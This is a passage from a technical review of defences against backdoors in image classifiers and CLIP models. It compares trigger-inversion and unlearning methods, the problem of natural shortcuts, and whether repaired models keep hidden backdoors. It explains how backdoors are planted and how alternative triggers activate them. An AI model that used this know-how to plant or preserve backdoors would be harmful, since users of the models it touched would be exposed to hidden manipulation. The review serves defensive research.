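A trigger search can return any pattern that produces the target label, regardless of why it works. In a backdoored model, that pattern can be one of three things. An alternative trigger is a pattern that activates the planted backdoor even though nobody planted the pattern itself. A natural shortcut works because it contains features of the target class, and it also works in models that nobody has poisoned. An adversarial perturbation is a change to many pixels, often too faint to notice, computed from the model's gradients to push an image across a decision boundary. Networks without a backdoor are also vulnerable to such perturbations.

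| What the search found | Does the same search succeed on a clean model? | Usually works on | What unlearning it teaches the model to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative trigger | No | Most images | Features the backdoor uses |
| Natural shortcut | Yes | Many images, often of one similar class | Features of the target class |
| Adversarial perturbation | Yes | One image | That change to that image |

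The defender has reason to expect transfer only when the search finds an alternative trigger. In the earlier example with two features, the target label "airplane" had weights (3, 1) and a threshold of 4, and the planted trigger's shift of (2, 0) scored 6. Suppose real airplanes produce the second feature, and the search returns a natural shortcut with the shift (0, 5). It scores 5, which is above the threshold, so it works. Unlearning it until it scores 3 changes the weights to (3, 0.6). The planted trigger still scores 6 because its shift is perpendicular to the shortcut's, but the model now gives 40% less weight to a feature it needs to recognise airplanes.

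In real cases, a planted trigger can overlap with a natural shortcut. The Narcissus trigger, for example, is made from features of the target class, so unlearning a natural shortcut might also weaken the trigger.

### One backdoor, many working patches

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, asked whether someone with access to a backdoored model, but not to its trigger or training data, could make a trigger of their own. (*Isolate Trigger* is by a different group.)

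Their method relies on a person looking at altered images. Adversarial perturbations of an ordinary network look like noise, so Sun and colleagues first make the network less sensitive to small changes. They put a denoising network *D* in front of the classifier *f*, add random noise δ to the image many times, and take the most common label:

$$f_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(D(x+\delta)) = c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

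Changing this smoothed classifier's answer takes a large perturbation, and large perturbations tend to show recognisable features. Sun and colleagues computed perturbations that move images away from their correct label, without specifying a new one. For backdoored models, the altered images contained dense spots of colour, which usually matched colours in the planted trigger. A person then picks a spot and turns it into a 30×30 patch by cropping it or by filling a square with one of its colours.

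They tested this on classifiers for two or five ImageNet classes, backdoored with BadNets and with two attacks that keep the training labels correct. The planted trigger was a 30×30 square of random colours. The table gives the ASR of each kind of patch:

| Attack | Classes | Planted trigger | Patch made by hand | MESA | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.60% | 98.80% | 65.29% | 20.39% |
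| BadNets | 5 | 72.60% | 89.20% | 43.60% | 11.02% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.00% | 99.80% | 54.92% | 14.93% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.55% | 82.30% | 50.29% | 14.32% |
| Clean-label | 2 | 90.00% | 93.80% | 35.90% | 8.23% |
| Clean-label | 5 | 58.95% | 67.90% | 40.05% | 18.02% |

The handmade patches beat the planted trigger in every row. Patches cropped at random from the same altered images mostly failed, so it mattered which spot the person chose. The comparison somewhat favours the handmade patches, because the 89.20% for BadNets is the best result among several patches. The test sets were also small, with only 50 or 200 images.

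A patch can work without resembling the planted trigger. In one model, a black and white trigger, coloured like the pandas the model had to recognise, had an ASR of 75.80%. Two noisy crops that looked nothing like it reached 88.60% and 83.00%. Sun and colleagues also attacked models from TrojAI, a US government competition in detecting backdoors, without knowing the exact triggers. They sampled 20 models from each of four rounds, and the average ASR ranged from 82.20% to 98.76%.

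MESA, in the table's fifth column, comes from *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019), which proposed that a backdoored model has a distribution of triggers. As part of a defence, MESA learns to generate triggers from that distribution. When Sun and colleagues used it for attack, its triggers succeeded 36% to 65% of the time, much more often than random crops but less often than the planted trigger. A defender might therefore unlearn many generated triggers instead of one. If these triggers shift the model's features in different directions, together they are more likely to cover the planted trigger's direction.

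### Do the patches also work on clean models?

A patch can fool a classifier that has no backdoor, so Sun and colleagues repeated their procedure on clean models. On clean ImageNet classifiers, they saw no obvious pattern until they tripled the size of the perturbation, and the patches they then made caused few errors.

They also ran a user study with 15 people who knew some machine learning but were new to backdoors. The five who used the full method had to judge which of 50 TrojAI models had a backdoor. Their patches had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 97% on backdoored models and 6% on clean ones. This is good evidence that poisoning created the weakness, since the same people used the same method on both kinds of model.

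The results for two other clean TrojAI models are less reassuring. Sun and colleagues report only that these models still classified more than half of the patched images correctly, so the error rate could have been close to 50%. An error rate that high could reflect natural shortcuts, but it counts every wrong label, so the models may have assigned fewer images to any single class.

Sun and colleagues showed that alternative triggers exist, but they did no unlearning, so their work does not measure transfer. Their training method does make some transfer plausible. For BadNets and the hidden-trigger attack, they retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network on the poisoned data. The features stayed the same, so the backdoor lies entirely in how the last layer weighs them. A handmade patch that works only on the poisoned model must depend on those altered weights, as the planted trigger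 does. Unlearning the patch would change some of the same weights, though how much this weakens the planted trigger still depends on the angle between the feature shifts the two cause. When poisoning also changes the earlier layers, the two patterns may have less in common.

### A patch that means "television"

Abdelraheem and colleagues found a natural shortcut while repairing a CLIP model. They had planted a backdoor that made the model classify images with SIG's stripes as "banana". They searched for the trigger with DECREE, which returned a small patch, and the backdoored model consistently classified images with that patch as "television". A defender would have concluded that "television" was the target label. But the original, unpoisoned CLIP model also classified every image with the patch as "television".

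To find the real target, they compared the two models' scores for each label on images with the patch. The score for "banana" had changed most. In an invented example, the clean model might score "television" at 30 and "banana" at 10, and the backdoored model might score them at 31 and 18. Both models predict "television", but poisoning has raised the "banana" score by 8 and the "television" score by only 1. The patch is therefore mainly a natural shortcut, but it also seems to activate the backdoor weakly.

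Abdelraheem and colleagues report that the same comparison identified the target in their other main CLIP experiments. The comparison requires a clean version of the same model. A defender has one if the suspect model was fine-tuned from a public model, but usually doesn't if a supplier trained it from scratch.

They then repaired the model, apparently with the target label corrected to "banana":

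| Repair | ASR of the stripes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.01% | 61.36% |
| Gradient ascent, reconstructed patch | 3.01% | 56.52% |
| TBAR, reconstructed patch | 5.43% | 55.41% |
| Gradient ascent, planted stripes | 0.10% | 58.25% |
| TBAR, planted stripes | 0.42% | 59.02% |
| Three kinds of fine-tuning on clean images | 4.34% to 10.26% | 51.12% to 52.61% |

So unlearning a patch that looked like a shortcut to "television" nearly removed a backdoor to "banana". This seems to contradict the idea that natural shortcuts don't transfer, but the patch had some effect on the "banana" score, which may have been enough for the unlearning to transfer. The backdoor was also easy to disturb, since fine-tuning on clean images lowered its ASR to about the same level, though it reduced accuracy more.

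The repair may also have suppressed the label instead of removing the backdoor. Gradient ascent could have made the model less likely to predict "banana" for any image, which would lower the ASR of every trigger with that target. The test set has 1,000 classes, so a model that never recognised bananas would lose only 0.1 percentage points of clean accuracy. Accuracy on real bananas would reveal this, but Abdelraheem and colleagues don't report it. They also don't report what happens to the stripes if the defender unlearns the patch with "television" as the target, which is the mistake a defender without a clean model would make.

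### How common natural shortcuts are

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe such a shortcut in a public ImageNet model that nobody had knowingly poisoned. A 25×25-pixel patch showing what looks like the eye and beak of a junco, a small bird, made the model label 78% of hummingbird images "junco". They argue that such shortcuts are inevitable, because whatever distinguishes two similar classes can also make the model mistake one for the other.

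Natural shortcuts cause many false alarms. In TrojAI's second round, some classes were synthetic traffic signs that differed only in a small symbol. For one pair of blue octagons, the search recovered the other sign's symbol. Liu and colleagues tested ABS, a search that uses the behaviour of individual neurons to decide which labels to examine. With patterns of up to 900 pixels, ABS flagged 254 of 276 models backdoored with a polygon, but also 218 of 552 clean models. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted polygons, ABS flagged more than 400 of the clean models.

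EX-RAY tries to separate the two by looking at features inside the network. For a source class and a target class, it finds the smallest set of features that distinguishes them, meaning that swapping these features between images of the two classes also swaps their labels. It records the result as a mask *M*₁, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. It then makes a second mask, *M*₂, for the features that distinguish source images with the recovered pattern from the same images without it. The overlap between the masks is

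$$\frac{\sum_i \min(M_1[i],\, M_2[i])}{\min\big(\sum_i M_1[i],\; \sum_i M_2[i]\big)}$$

If the overlap exceeds 0.8, EX-RAY treats the pattern as natural. The junco patch should give a high overlap, because the features it adds to a hummingbird distinguish juncos from hummingbirds. A purple polygon unrelated to either class should give a low overlap.

On the polygon models, adding EX-RAY to ABS cut the number of clean models flagged from 218 to 19, but it also cut the number of backdoored models correctly flagged from 254 to 198. In one of the backdoored models it missed, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the source and target classes differed mainly in whether their signs had a red or white border. The trigger therefore used much the same features as a natural shortcut would.

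### Natural shortcuts are harder to unlearn

Liu and colleagues also compared how well unlearning removes the two kinds of pattern in five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 models. In each model, they reconstructed a pattern, stamped it on images of the source class, fine-tuned the model with the correct labels, and repeated this until accuracy had fallen by a set amount. They then measured how large a new pattern had to be to produce the same false label.

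| Pattern | Size before | Size after | Clean accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, one model | 21 | 106 | not given |
| Natural, one model | 24 | 59 | not given |
| Planted, average of five models | 19 | 97 | 86.4% / 85.4% |
| Natural, average of five models | 25.8 | 60.2 | 88.7% / 85.9% |

The natural shortcuts were harder to remove, and unlearning them reduced accuracy more. In the single clean model, the shortcut led from class 3 to class 5, which are cats and dogs in CIFAR-10's usual numbering. A model can't classify both correctly if it ignores the features that distinguish them.

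Liu and colleagues also list the pattern sizes for all 90 pairs of classes in the single backdoored model. These allow a better comparison because both kinds of pattern seem to occur in the same network. The planted backdoor turned cars (class 1) into airplanes (class 0), and the search needed a pattern of size 21 to do this. A pattern of size 21 could also turn ships into airplanes, a pair the attacker had not chosen. After unlearning, the size rose to 106 for cars but only to 50 for ships, the smallest of all 90. Ships were also easy to turn into airplanes in the clean model, where a pattern of size 29 was enough. The ship pattern was therefore probably at least partly natural, perhaps because ships and airplanes often appear against a plain blue background.

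The other seven source classes provide some evidence of transfer. Before the repair, the patterns that turned them into airplanes had an average size of 33, compared with 58 for other target classes. The planted backdoor had evidently spread to classes the attacker did not choose. After the repair, the averages were 102 for airplane and 95 for the other targets. Unlearning therefore removed the airplane label's advantage for these seven classes too, although the repair had stamped the pattern only on cars.

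Liu and colleagues call the repair experiment a source of "initial insights", and they measured the size of newly recovered patterns instead of the ASR of the planted trigger. The planted trigger may still work even if a new search needs a pattern of size 106.

They also unlearned natural shortcuts only in clean models, which have no planted trigger to test. The claim that unlearning a natural shortcut leaves a planted backdoor working is therefore still based mostly on reasoning. Arazzi and Nocera's failed repair of Narcissus in VGG-19, which unlearned patterns only for the wrong classes, is consistent with the claim. But the CLIP repair, which started from a natural shortcut and apparently a corrected label, seems to be evidence against it.

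### A search guided by the planted trigger

Gorka Abad and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, that even when a repair makes the planted trigger useless, the backdoor remains and other patterns can still activate it. They tested ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with backdoors planted by BadNets, Blend, WaNet and the input-aware attack.

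They begin by measuring how the planted trigger shifts an image's features in the layer before the final decision. The average features of clean images are *μ*_clean, and those of the same images with the planted trigger are *μ*_trig. The backdoor direction is the difference, scaled to a length of 1:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

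To check that this direction matters, they shifted the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images along *d* without changing any pixels. In a BadNets model, the average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

Their guided search then changes an image *x* into *x′*, with no pixel value changing by more than a limit ε, so as to maximise

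$$J(x') = -\,\text{CE}\big(f(x'),\, t\big) + \beta\, \varphi(x')\cdot d$$

Here CE is the classification loss for the target label *t*, and φ(*x′*) is the changed image's feature vector. The first term rewards changes that produce the target label, and the second rewards features that point along *d*. Without the second term, this is a standard targeted adversarial attack. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the guided search succeeded on 92% to 100% of images when each pixel value could change by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels. Its lowest success rate in any setting was 63%, for the input-aware attack on TinyImageNet.

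Abad and colleagues next tested whether the search still works after a repair. In one test, they assumed the defender had recovered the planted trigger exactly. They fine-tuned the model for five passes on data in which a tenth of the images carried the trigger with their correct labels. They report that the planted trigger's ASR fell close to the level of random guessing, except for the input-aware trigger, which unlearning did not fully remove. Perturbations that the guided search had found before the repair often still worked, and a new search on the repaired model again produced strong attacks.

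They also tried two repairs that don't need a trigger. BAN fine-tunes the model while adversarial noise disturbs its neurons, and NAD is the Neural Attention Distillation method already tested on SIG. These are the results for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18:

| Attack | Planted trigger after BAN | Guided search after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Guided search after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
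| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

With ten classes, random guessing would give about 10%, so both repairs nearly or completely disabled the planted triggers. But the guided search still reached the target label for 63% to 87% of images. Abad and colleagues conclude that these repairs suppress the trigger but leave the backdoor in place.

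### Does the guided search find the backdoor?

That conclusion holds only if the guided perturbations use the backdoor. They may instead be ordinary adversarial perturbations, which would also work on a model without a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the planted triggers, not with the guided search or the standard targeted attack. The triggers reached the target label about as often as chance, as expected for models that had not been trained to respond to them. Researchers have known for years that ordinary networks are vulnerable to small perturbations, which is why Sun and colleagues smoothed their models before looking for triggers. If a standard attack also fools a clean ResNet-18 on more than 90% of images, then a success rate of 63% to 87% after a repair is not evidence that the backdoor survived.

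The standard attack did at least as well as the guided search on the backdoored models too. With the 32-level limit, Abad and colleagues report both success rates for ResNet-18 on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Search | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 99.89% | 99.67% | 100.0% | 93.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Guided | 99.78% | 99.53% | 100.0% | 92.36% |
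| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 98.37% | 95.48% | 99.17% | 82.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | Guided | 96.32% | 94.19% | 98.66% | 79.96% |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 93.20% | 98.08% | 96.36% | 68.80% |
| TinyImageNet | Guided | 89.48% | 97.52% | 96.30% | 63.44% |

Knowing the backdoor direction did not help the search reach the target label in any of the twelve cases. Abad and colleagues suggest that the backdoor occupies such a large region of feature space that both methods end up in it. But the results would be the same if both methods found ordinary adversarial perturbations and the backdoor made no difference.

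Abad and colleagues introduced the guidance, which forces the features to move along *d*, to rule out this second explanation. But movement along *d* may not be specific to the backdoor. They found that *d* strongly raises the target label's score and has little effect on the others. Any change that makes the model answer "airplane" has to raise the airplane score relative to the others, so it is likely to move the features at least partly along *d*. Photographs of real airplanes may have features that point the same way. Comparing those features with *d* would show how much of *d* comes from the backdoor and how much from the class, but they don't report this comparison.

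The way they define the "backdoor region" adds to the problem. They first describe it as some part of the feature space that the model classifies as the target, but later define it as all of that space:

$$R_t = \{\, z : g(z) = t \,\}$$

Here *z* is a feature vector and *g* is the part of the network that turns features into a label. Under this definition, every airplane the model correctly recognises is in the backdoor region, and so is every successful adversarial perturbation with that target. A clean model also has such a region. Saying that an attack reaches the backdoor region therefore means only that the attack succeeded.

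Another of their experiments gives further reason for doubt. They perturbed CIFAR-10 images just enough for the model to misclassify them, without aiming for a particular label. The target label should have come up often if poisoning had made it unusually easy to reach with small changes, but it was among the least common results, at only 1.03% for WaNet. Abad and colleagues reply that the backdoor region may exist but lie far from most images. That is possible, since an untargeted attack crosses the nearest boundary. Still, the result gives no evidence that small perturbations exploit the backdoor.

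Unlike a trigger, the perturbations also have to be computed separately for each image, with access to the model's gradients every time. An attacker can stamp a white square, or one of Sun and colleagues' handmade patches, on any image without running the model. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations are specific to each image. They write that a single pattern that worked across many images would be the strongest evidence for their claim, but leave that to future work.

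A defender who doesn't know the planted trigger can't run the guided search either, because computing *d* requires the trigger. Even with the trigger, *d* may no longer be meaningful after a repair. Suppose the trigger shifted the features by 10 units before the repair and shifts them by only 0.1 afterwards. Scaling both shifts to a length of 1 makes them look equally strong, although the smaller one may be mostly noise. If Abad and colleagues recalculated *d* for the repaired models, the guidance may have added little, and the search would have depended mostly on the classification term.

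### Unlearning the guided perturbations

In the experiment closest to what a real defender does, Abad and colleagues unlearned the perturbations from the guided search instead of the planted trigger, then retested the model. They write that this was largely ineffective at removing the original trigger. However, as with the Blend result mentioned earlier, their tables for all four attacks give only the success rates of the unlearned perturbations and of newly computed ones, not the planted trigger's ASR.

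With a limit of 8 brightness levels, the unlearned perturbations still succeeded on 96% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images in the ResNet-18 models backdoored with BadNets, Blend or WaNet. One likely reason is that each perturbation fits a single image, so the network can learn to classify those altered images correctly without becoming resistant to other perturbations. Adversarial training usually avoids this by computing new perturbations as the model changes, and I-BAU does the same with its shared perturbation.

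The input-aware attack's success rate was probably low even before unlearning. Abad and colleagues describe its rate of 17.76% after unlearning as a drop to near-random levels, which would make it an exception, but the standard attack with the same limit reached only 22.34% on the input-aware model before any repair. In eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and attack, the rate after unlearning is within five percentage points of the standard attack's rate before it, so the repair seems to have changed very little.

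The BAN and NAD results therefore show that repaired models are still easy to fool with small targeted changes, but not that they are easier to fool than models that never had a backdoor. Showing that a backdoor survived would need evidence like that of Sun and colleagues: a single patch that works on most images in the repaired model, when the same search fails on clean models. Sun and colleagues never tried their method on a repaired model.

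## Searches that drop the fixed-patch assumption

Neural Cleanse looks for a small, fixed patch, so it often misses warps, input-aware patterns and faint image-wide triggers. Later searches let the trigger change the whole image and mainly constrain the network's internal activations instead. They then need another way to tell a trigger from an arbitrary change that produces the same label.

A better search doesn't necessarily lead to a better repair, and several of these methods don't unlearn what they find. FeatureRE edits neurons directly, UNICORN only searches, and BAN trains the model against noise in its weights. Only BTI-DBF fine-tunes on its reconstructions with correct labels.

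### Fixed features instead of fixed pixels

A warp changes each image's pixels differently, but the network still has to map all those changes to one label. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) therefore look for a trigger that is constant in feature space. They backdoored ResNet-18 models with six attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack, and plotted activations in the last convolutional layer. In the neurons that mattered most to the backdoor, most triggered images produced similar activations, whatever the images showed.

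Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network into a part *A* that computes the features and a part *B* that turns them into a label. It trains an image-to-image network *F* to add the trigger, along with a mask *m* that selects neurons instead of pixels:

$$\min_{F,m}\;\ell\big(y_t,\;B((1-m)\odot A(x)+m\odot v)\big), \qquad v=\text{mean of } A(F(x))$$

The symbol ⊙ means element-wise multiplication. The search takes the features of a clean image, overwrites the selected neurons with fixed values *v*, and checks whether the network gives the candidate label. The values come from images that *F* has altered. *F* may change an image only slightly, and the selected neurons must respond almost identically to all altered images. By default, the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. If the substitution produces the candidate label on more than 80% of images, FeatureRE flags the model.

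FeatureRE still limits the size of the trigger, but it measures size by the number of neurons the trigger affects. A faint cartoon over the whole picture counts as no larger than a white square if both affect the same number of neurons.

With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE correctly classified 93% of CIFAR-10 models as clean or backdoored in a test with the WaNet attack, and 95% in a test with the input-aware attack. Half the models in each test were clean. K-arm, a faster search for patches, correctly classified 73% and 55%.

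To repair a model, FeatureRE reverses the sign of each selected neuron's activation, without any training. This cut the ASR of WaNet from 98.17% to 0.04%, of the input-aware attack from 92.44% to 0.38%, and of a photo filter from 98.98% to 0.29%. Clean accuracy barely changed. These are strong results, but they don't show whether unlearning the images from *F* would also stop the planted trigger from working.

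The method still assumes that the backdoor uses a small set of neurons that work independently of the rest. Wang, Mei and colleagues also trained backdoored models to violate this assumption. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, but the models' clean accuracy also fell, from 94.34% to 87.36%.

### Searching for the space as well

*UNICORN*, by the same group, keeps the mask and pattern but applies them after transforming the image. This could help with triggers like SIG's stripes, which change nearly every pixel. If the image is written as a sum of waves, the stripes change only one frequency, so a tiny mask is enough.

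UNICORN learns the transformation. One network, *P*, converts the image into another representation, and a second, *Q*, converts it back:

$$x' = Q\big((1-m)\odot P(x) + m\odot \Delta\big)$$

If *P* and *Q* leave their inputs unchanged, this formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. The search trains both networks together with the mask and pattern. *Q* must undo *P*, the mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the altered image must look similar to the original.

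A further constraint is that the activations the trigger causes in a small set of neurons must produce the target label even when all the other activations come from a different image. Without this constraint, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers fell from 94.25% to 64.56% on one network.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, UNICORN's reconstruction of the WaNet trigger sent 99.95% of images to the target label, compared with 61.90% for Neural Cleanse. For three photo filters, the rates were 94.57% to 97.50% with UNICORN and 63.63% to 73.93% with Neural Cleanse. In the filter test, UNICORN classified 97.5% of models correctly, while Neural Cleanse classified 52.5% correctly, little better than guessing.

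All of these figures describe the search and do not measure the planted trigger's ASR after unlearning. The eight attacks tested do not include the input-aware one. UNICORN still needs to find a representation in which one small mask and one pattern work for every image.

### Separating the benign features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN look for the backdoor directly, one candidate label at a time. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start from what the defender actually has, which is clean images. Their method, BTI-DBF, finds the features that clean images need and treats the remaining ones as suspect. It begins with a feature mask:

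$$\min_{m}\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(y,\,B(A(x)\odot m)\big)-\ell\big(y,\,B(A(x)\odot(1-m))\big)\Big]$$

The first term is low if the features inside the mask are enough to classify the image correctly. The second term is subtracted, so the objective favors a mask when the features outside it classify the image badly on their own.

BTI-DBF then trains a generator *G* that alters each image:

$$\min_{G}\sum_{x}\Big[\big\|(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot m\big\|-\big\|(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\big\|\Big], \quad \|x-G(x)\|\le\tau$$

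*G* should leave the benign features alone and move the others as far as possible without changing the image by more than τ. Because *G* can change each image differently, it can imitate a warp or an input-aware pattern. Neither formula contains a target label, so the defender doesn't have to repeat the search for each class. On CIFAR-10, the search took about a minute, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

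Finally, the defender fine-tunes the model on clean images and the generator's versions of them, both with correct labels, while training it to produce similar features for the two images in each pair. The defender then rebuilds the mask and the generator from the partly repaired model and unlearns again, for five rounds in total.

Xu, Huang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 models with clean data equal to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Their blended trigger was random noise mixed in at 10%. The table gives the planted trigger's ASR:

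| Repair | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.31% | 99.59% | 99.41% |
| BTI-DBF, one round | 31.79% | 10.51% | 6.84% |
| BTI-DBF, repeated rounds | 7.92% | 0.94% | 1.22% |
| Repeated rounds without separating benign features | 18.58% | 28.39% | 33.87% |

BTI-DBF was better at detecting the blended trigger's backdoor than at removing it. In separate detection tests, its images identified the correct target label in all 50 runs, but one round of unlearning left the planted trigger working on almost a third of images.

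The last row is a partial control. Without the separation, the generator moves all the features as far as it can, much like an ordinary adversarial attack. Unlearning the resulting images left an ASR of around 30% for WaNet and the input-aware attack, so the better reconstructions seem to have contributed to the repair, at least with this training schedule. A repair with clean images alone would have been a more direct comparison, but Xu, Huang and colleagues don't report one.

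### When the mask calls everything benign

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in BTI-DBF's first step. The mask has no size limit, so it can grow until it covers almost every feature. The features inside it then classify well because nothing is missing, and the features outside it classify badly because they are all zero.

A network that receives only zeros gives every image the same output. With ten equally common classes, the average loss of a constant output is at least ln 10, or about 2.30. A loss that high satisfies the objective, even though the mask has not separated anything.

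If *m* is 1 everywhere, the second term in the generator's formula disappears and the best *G* returns each image unchanged. The "unlearning" is then ordinary fine-tuning on clean images.

In the ResNet-18 models that Xu, Liu and colleagues examined, a full mask has a size of 8,192. BTI-DBF's masks reached 8,054 for a BadNets patch and 8,118 for a blended trigger. Adding a size penalty reduced them to 2,259 and 2,085 and raised the number of blended backdoors detected from 0 to 20 out of 20.

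For WaNet and the input-aware attack, the masks stayed large even with the penalty. Xu, Liu and colleagues argue that these attacks leave more prominent backdoor features, which are easier to separate. Their input-aware result supports this only weakly, because the mask measured 7,899 and the features outside it had a loss of 2.25, close to what an empty set would give. They treat a similar loss in the BadNets model as a sign that the mask had failed.

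BAN looks for a backdoor by multiplying each neuron's weights and bias by factors near 1, chosen to make the model misclassify as many clean images as possible. The errors spread over many labels in a clean model but tend to land on the target label in a backdoored one. To make this difference clearer, BAN passes only the features outside the penalised mask to the final layer. It flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one label.

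BAN's repair doesn't reconstruct a trigger either. It fine-tunes the model to classify clean images correctly both with and without the noise. This relies on the noise activating the backdoor much as the planted trigger does. A targeted search can still fool models repaired with BAN, though it may do so without using the backdoor.

### Finding the label and removing the backdoor

The two papers report tests of several of these methods on the same three attacks (blended, WaNet and input-aware), using ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. Xu, Huang and colleagues measured how often a reconstructed trigger pointed to the right label, which guessing would do 10% of the time. Xu, Liu and colleagues counted how many of 20 models each method flagged. Each cell lists the results for the three attacks in that order.

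| Method | Runs that found the right label | Backdoored models flagged, out of 20 | Clean models flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 100% / 16% / 18% | 20 / 11 / 0 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 92% / 18% / 22% | 20 / 15 / 15 | 2 |
| UNICORN | 96% / 86% / 18% | 19 / 20 / 11 | 6 |
| BTI-DBF | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0 / 7 / 19 | 0 |
| BAN | not tested | 18 / 20 / 20 | 0 |

The newer methods are usually better at detecting WaNet and the input-aware attack. Neural Cleanse did well on the blended triggers, so it can sometimes detect a faint image-wide trigger. UNICORN flagged six clean models, possibly because a flexible search has more ways to reach a label without a backdoor.

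BTI-DBF's results vary widely between research groups. It found the right label for every blended backdoor in its creators' experiments but flagged none in experiments by Xu, Liu and colleagues. The two groups used different measures and models, but the gap is too large to take either figure as typical.

Neither paper unlearned Neural Cleanse's patterns from these models, so there is no matching baseline for repair. Xu, Liu and colleagues do include the control that was missing from the BTI-DBF experiments, fine-tuning on clean images alone. Each cell gives the planted trigger's ASR, then clean accuracy:

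| Repair | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% / 94.60% | 99.37% / 93.57% | 97.88% / 93.17% |
| Clean images only | 99.99% / 93.07% | 1.10% / 93.05% | 0.46% / 94.11% |
| FeatureRE | 39.28% / 93.20% | 0.03% / 93.67% | 0.00% / 92.73% |
| BTI-DBF | 100.00% / 91.86% | 4.89% / 90.30% | 1.59% / 89.54% |
| BAN | 4.10% / 92.72% | 0.91% / 92.05% | 1.48% / 92.78% |

On WaNet and the input-aware attack, using clean images alone worked better than BTI-DBF on both measures. The same happened on larger images from 200 ImageNet classes. So, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, these backdoors were easy to remove without reconstructing the trigger.

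Blended is the more informative test, because fine-tuning on clean images hardly weakened it. BTI-DBF left its ASR at 100%, compared with the 7.92% its creators report. A full mask would explain the failure, since the method would then amount to the same fine-tuning. The repair table covers only the original BTI-DBF, so it doesn't show whether the size penalty would also fix the repair.

The reconstruction did seem to help against one warping attack, an all-to-all version of WaNet. Clean images left an ASR of 18.03%, while BTI-DBF left 1.72% and BAN 1.11%.

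FeatureRE's result on the input-aware attack is the opposite of BTI-DBF's first-round result on the blended trigger. Xu, Huang and colleagues report that FeatureRE found the right label in only 22% of runs, yet its repair cut the ASR to 0.39%. The repair may have used a known target label. Or, since the repair uses only the mask, it may have worked because the mask selected the right neurons even when the altered images didn't produce the right label.

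A method that handles difficult triggers can still fail on simple ones. FeatureRE left a plain BadNets patch with an attack success rate of 99.79% in tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues, and 100% on traffic signs in tests by Xu, Huang and colleagues.

### Image–text models

A model such as CLIP can compare an image with any caption, so it has no fixed list of labels to search. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) first looks for a likely target label. It computes a single adversarial perturbation that makes the model misclassify images in general, then chooses the label whose frequency among the model's predictions rises most. In a model with a backdoor to "mushroom", that label's frequency rose by 97.23 percentage points, while the runner-up, "agaric", rose by 2.13. Some label will rise most even in a clean model, so this step alone can't establish that a model has a backdoor.

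InverTune's search is closer to Neural Cleanse than to the feature-space searches. It optimises a pixel mask and a pattern, rewarding a match with the target caption and penalising the mask's size and changes to the image's appearance and its representation in the model.

At the default weight for the size penalty, the reconstructed triggers worked on 90.21% of images for a blended backdoor and 90.81% for WaNet. With a weight ten times as high, the rates fell to 10.02% and 20.03%. A search for a mask and a pattern can therefore find something useful for an image-wide trigger if the penalty is weak enough.

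InverTune then identifies the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger and trains them to respond the same way with and without it. Another loss term preserves the original matches between clean images and captions. This step needs 64 clean images, although the whole method uses 50,000.

Sun, Li and colleagues also ran the same tuning with the adversarial perturbation from the first step in place of the reconstructed trigger. These are the results on ImageNet for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, again with ASR followed by clean accuracy:

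| Repair | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.35% / 58.74% | 96.18% / 58.64% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 64.10% / 54.64% | 58.38% / 54.59% |
| InverTune with the adversarial perturbation | 89.92% / 53.46% | 25.74% / 52.25% |
| InverTune with the reconstructed trigger | 0.14% / 53.50% | 0.09% / 54.76% |

Only the pattern changed between the last two rows, which is good evidence that the reconstruction itself can affect how well unlearning works. A perturbation that identifies the target label may be nearly useless for removing the backdoor.

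The experiment doesn't include the input-aware attack. Its attacker poisons the fine-tuning data, so WaNet may have lacked the extra noise training that makes its trigger hard to reconstruct. InverTune also aligns activations instead of training on correct labels, so the result may not apply to ordinary unlearning.

### Training against the worst case

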